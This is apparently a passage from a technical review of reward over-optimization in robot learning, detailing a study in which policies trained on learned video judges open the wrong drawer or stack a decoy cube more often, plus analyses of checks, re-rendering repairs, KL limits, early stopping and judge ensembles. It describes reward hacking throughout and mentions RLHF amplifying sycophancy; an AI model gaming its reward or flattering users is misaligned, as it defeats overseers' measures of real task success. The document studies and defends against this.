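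*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) handles this by treating unlabelled episodes as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the assumed share of successes. The training loss is

η × (cost of calling known successes successes) + (cost of calling all unlabelled states failures) − η × (cost of calling known successes failures)

The last term cancels the penalty that successes hidden in the unlabelled data would otherwise add. The paper sets η to 0.5 throughout. That may be reasonable for a fixed set of recordings, but a robot that collects its own data during training starts with almost no successes and, if training goes well, ends with mostly successes, so no single value would suit the whole run.

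Some recent work has gone back to a fixed classifier and focused on improving its negative examples. For *PAKT* (2026), a person controlled the robot before training and held a button whenever the task was complete, which gave about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. Because the classifier is fixed, it never learns to reject the robot's real successes, but it also can't learn from a trick that the robot discovers during training. Its reliability therefore depends on how many of the robot's possible mistakes the person thought to stage.

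## How further training makes wrong outcomes more common

The drawer experiment mentioned earlier, in which success and wrong-object failures rose together, comes from *CriticHack*, an October 2026 study. Luo and colleagues trained robot policies on frozen visual rewards and judged the results using the simulator's state, which the reward models don't receive.

### Learned judges and an image-text similarity

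Most of the study's rewards come from Robometer and RoboReward, vision-language models trained to rate how well a robot in a video follows an instruction, so they don't measure a distance between embeddings. The study also uses LIV, the encoder that FuRL started from, in a second, more restricted protocol. LIV's reward is an image-text similarity.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built *Robometer* by training a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, Robometer estimates the robot's progress and the probability that it has succeeded. Some training examples pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set the progress to zero, to teach the model to give no credit for doing the wrong task well. Others play part of a video backwards.

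In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the progress of a whole episode from 1 to 5. Most public robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or changing a video's instruction, sometimes only slightly. Across three simulated tasks, reward models' accuracy on recorded episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the robots trained with them.

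Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward, when used to train a real arm, often gave the top score for the wrong behaviour, such as picking up a different object. Training with RoboReward raised success from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also uses Robometer, as an "oracle reward upper bound" when testing its own reward.

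### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment by Luo and colleagues, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An episode counts as a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the robot achieves little.

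The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that generates short sequences of arm movements by removing noise in steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it further for 40 rounds of 126 episodes, with the judge's score at the end of each episode as the only reward. Control runs replaced that score with the distance the middle drawer had actually opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

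| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The researchers later added three more runs for each of the first two rewards. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the four Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the four control runs, which used the ground-truth reward.

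The published recipe penalizes the robot for every step, rewards it for predicted progress, and ends the episode once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer episodes, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of the successes. The wrong-object failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average compared with step 295 for the successes, so opening the wrong drawer avoided some of the step penalties.

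The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, with 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The 14.2-point gap between the last two rows has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0 points, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain. But each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

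### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

For the first, Luo and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the initial policy's episodes it was 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. When they compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539. The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, which Robometer separated from successes with an AUROC of 0.914:

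(72 / 424) × 0.539 + (352 / 424) × 0.914 = 0.850

With these weights, a judge could make much worse errors. A judge that rated every wrong-object failure above every success, and all other failures below every success, would still have an AUROC of 0.83.

The researchers also scored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer gave a mean score of 0.75 to episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer and 0.60 to those in which it opened the top one. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. Robometer's score depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B had the same problem.

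Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on videos in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. But RoboReward's training already included near-miss instructions, so a modest number of such examples may not be enough.

The second check did not reveal the problem because many failures turned into successes. In a second set of runs, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards, the researchers compared each test episode before and after Robometer training. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. The success rate alone would have shown steady improvement.

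### Reweighting episodes by their reward

The increase in both outcomes follows from a standard model of training. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) over episodes τ that π produces. A large β keeps π close to π₀, so 1/β measures optimization pressure.

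At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one episode to another can't raise this total. The marginal value of extra probability must therefore be the same for every episode:

r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) − β = constant

Solving for π gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β) / M

Training multiplies each episode's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the episode's reward, then divides by M so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. If 1/β is small, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean reward of all the episodes in the same distribution. A wrong outcome can therefore become more common without scoring higher than a success.

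In the drawer task, the mean Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all episodes, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If we treat the reward as constant within each kind of outcome, the formula gives the following shares.

| Outcome | Initial share | Reward | Share at 1/β = 1 | Share at 1/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 23% | 61% |
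| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 18% | 37% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 58% | 2% |

For 1/β = 1, the weight for success is 0.172 × e^0.64 ≈ 0.326. The weights for wrong-object failures and other failures are about 0.259 and 0.822, so the success rate is 0.326 / (0.326 + 0.259 + 0.822) ≈ 23%. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as other failures become rarer. Successes start to replace wrong-object failures only when few other failures are left, because the scores for success and wrong-object failure differ by just 0.03. At 1/β = 30, 75% of outcomes would be successes and 25% would be wrong-object failures.

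Rewards vary within each kind of outcome, so Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial episodes one by one, choosing β so that the mean reward rose by as much as it had in training. This predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The model predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For one reward, it predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 15.5. Reweighting can only redistribute probability among behaviours that the initial policy already produced, whereas training also creates new ones.

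### Which outcomes compete

In the study's second task, the arm has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lies nearby. The initial policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swaps which one it stacks. A wrong-cube stack therefore replaces a correct one, so Luo and colleagues compared the rewards of the two instead of comparing wrong-cube stacks with all episodes.

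Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong-cube stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks averaged 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would favour the decoy. They settled on a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

| Position of the correct cube | Decoys in training | Prediction for wrong-cube stacks | Before | After |
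|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red and blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the first arrangement, training on the ground-truth reward eliminated wrong-cube stacks. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer also eliminated them and raised success to 88% and 84%. Whether training on Robometer produces a good policy can therefore depend on the positions of two cubes.

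The third arrangement was the hardest to predict. With the near-red decoy alone, Robometer's higher scores for the second position should have favoured wrong-cube stacks. With the blue decoy, the score depended more on which cube the robot stacked. The policy chose the same position for both decoys, and the researchers calculated that the combined rewards favoured the first position, where the correct cube lay. Applying the rule to each decoy separately would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red one.

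### When success falls

Stronger optimization can also reduce success if the wrong outcome has the highest rewards. The policy that had already trained on learned rewards started with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Robometer gave the successes a mean score of 0.63 and the wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.70, compared with an overall mean of 0.34.

| 1/β | Success | Wrong-object failure |
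|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% |
| 30 | 15% | 85% |

At first, successes and wrong-object failures both replace other failures. Once few other failures remain, wrong-object failures replace successes. This policy's actual training stayed in the first phase, raising success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same reweighting for language models that agree with users' false beliefs. It also analyses best-of-N selection, in which a program draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, as a planner does in a single round of search. When N is large, the result depends more on the highest scores than on the averages. For example, if one kind of failure fills the top 5% of scores, the program selects it with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one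 candidate, 40% for 10 and 99% for 100.

Luo and colleagues observed this second phase under their restricted protocol, which leaves the diffusion policy's network unchanged. The protocol trains only a selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In two drawer runs with Robometer as the reward and GRPO for training, successes out of 64 episodes fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

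The study's most direct test of a similarity reward is its LIV runs in this protocol. Over four runs of the stacking task, measured with the blue decoy, successes fell from 81 to 16 out of 256 episodes and wrong-cube stacks rose from 72 to 177. Training on the ground-truth reward instead raised successes to 226 but lowered LIV similarity in every run, so LIV scored correct behaviour lower than the initial selector's behaviour. Confusion between two similar reds can't explain the error, because the decoy was blue.

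LIV didn't increase wrong-cube stacks with the near-red decoy, or wrong-object failures in any of six drawer runs. But in four of those drawer runs, similarity rose clearly and wrong-object failures became rarer, while success didn't reliably improve. The selector had probably found a different failure that scored well and that a count of wrong drawers doesn't include.

### Checking a reward before training

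The reweighting formula needs only episodes from the initial policy, so an engineer can apply it before spending anything on training. Luo and colleagues propose this check:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the candidate reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the episodes they compete with.

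The check took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It predicted the result correctly in all nine studies that trained the full network, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. Across the restricted protocol's drawer runs that used Robometer, the gap between the mean reward of wrong-object failures and the overall mean reward had a correlation of 0.80 with the later change in those failures. The AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with that change.

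A simulator can compute the labels from the objects' positions. On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos, which is practical for a few hundred episodes. The researchers labeled the real-drawer trials this way, and Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials.

The nine studies cover only two tasks, and most use Robometer. The engineer also has to know which failure to label and which episodes it competes with, and the stacking task shows that identifying those episodes can be difficult. The check can't detect a trick that the initial policy never produces, so it is better suited to a policy that already works some of the time than to a robot that learns from scratch.

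### Putting the other objects back

If a reward fails the check, one repair is to remove the part of the score that the robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each simulated episode, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator to each of the eight frames that Robometer scores. They moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the frames again and gave them to Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed every drawer roughly where it started.

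In the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had favoured the decoy, wrong-cube stacks fell from 20% to 0% and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

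In one control, the final scene was rendered again without moving anything back. This still led to many wrong-cube stacks, so the reset made the difference. A second control used a simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm, and it reduced successes in the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. The initial policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successful episodes, so the rule cancelled the reward for nearly every success.

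Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a list of the objects that the instruction names and a simulator that can restore and edit a scene. It doesn't move the robot, so a hand hovering in front of the correct object would look the same in the new frames, and this repair wouldn't correct the 2017 camera trick.

With labels, an engineer can train a success classifier instead. The researchers fitted one to 384 labelled drawer episodes and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. This raised success by 15.5 points for the policy already trained on learned rewards and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged. The classifier alone did equally well, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.

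Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one ranked most successes below wrong-object failures. This happened because Robometer scored a correctly opened middle drawer higher under the instruction to open the top drawer than under the correct instruction.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from language models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the researchers let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its choices between answers. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and measured the large model's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, best-of-n selection followed

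R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the smaller model. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models and more training data gave a higher true reward.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the true reward. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

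Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons M behind its reward model. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 14.5, so a thousand times more data supports slightly less than twice the divergence and raises the ceiling on the gain by only 38%. In experiments with language models and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

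This formula doesn't give a safe limit for a CLIP reward, because CLIP learned from captions rather than comparisons of robot behaviour. In the reweighting model, the drawer task has no safe limit above zero, because wrong-object failures increase from the start of training. The measurements by Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. The table averages five Robometer runs that started from the policy already trained on learned rewards, and it gives changes in percentage points.

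| Training round | KL divergence per decision | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

A tighter limit would have reduced both the harm and the benefit. How far the policy moved also can't explain why Robometer did worse than the ground-truth reward, because in the main drawer experiment the two moved it almost equally far, by 2.46 and 2.33 per decision.

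### Stopping early

Any rule for stopping early, including the geometric one described earlier, needs separate evidence of true success. The learned score can't replace that evidence, because the true reward may begin to fall before the score levels off (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

A reward-hacking detector may supply some of this evidence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used one to decide when to stop training a language model. The resulting model beat both a model trained the ordinary way on the same reward model and one trained with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 judged the answers, so this comparison also depends on a learned judge.

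In the main drawer experiment, success rose in every Robometer run, so training could have continued through all 40 rounds under a rule to stop only when success dropped. An engineer would have to measure wrong-object failures separately during training to catch the problem.

### Averaging several judges

Another common defence is an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models so that an exploit has to work on most of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. If the averaged score is close to the true reward on the initial policy's outputs, the gain from optimizing it carries over to the true reward. The benefit depends on whether averaging removes the errors.

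Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how much error remains. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%. The remaining 50% comes from the error the judges share, which an optimizer can still exploit. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because if all the judges overrate an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer were that good. Disagreement between judges is therefore an unreliable way to detect errors, and finding a shared error requires an outside measure of quality.

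Robometer and RoboReward-8B, both fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, illustrate this problem. Both rated opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as a success. On the initial policy's drawer episodes, the average of their scores would be about 0.80 for successes, 0.78 for wrong-object failures and 0.56 over all episodes. That average would also fail the check before training.
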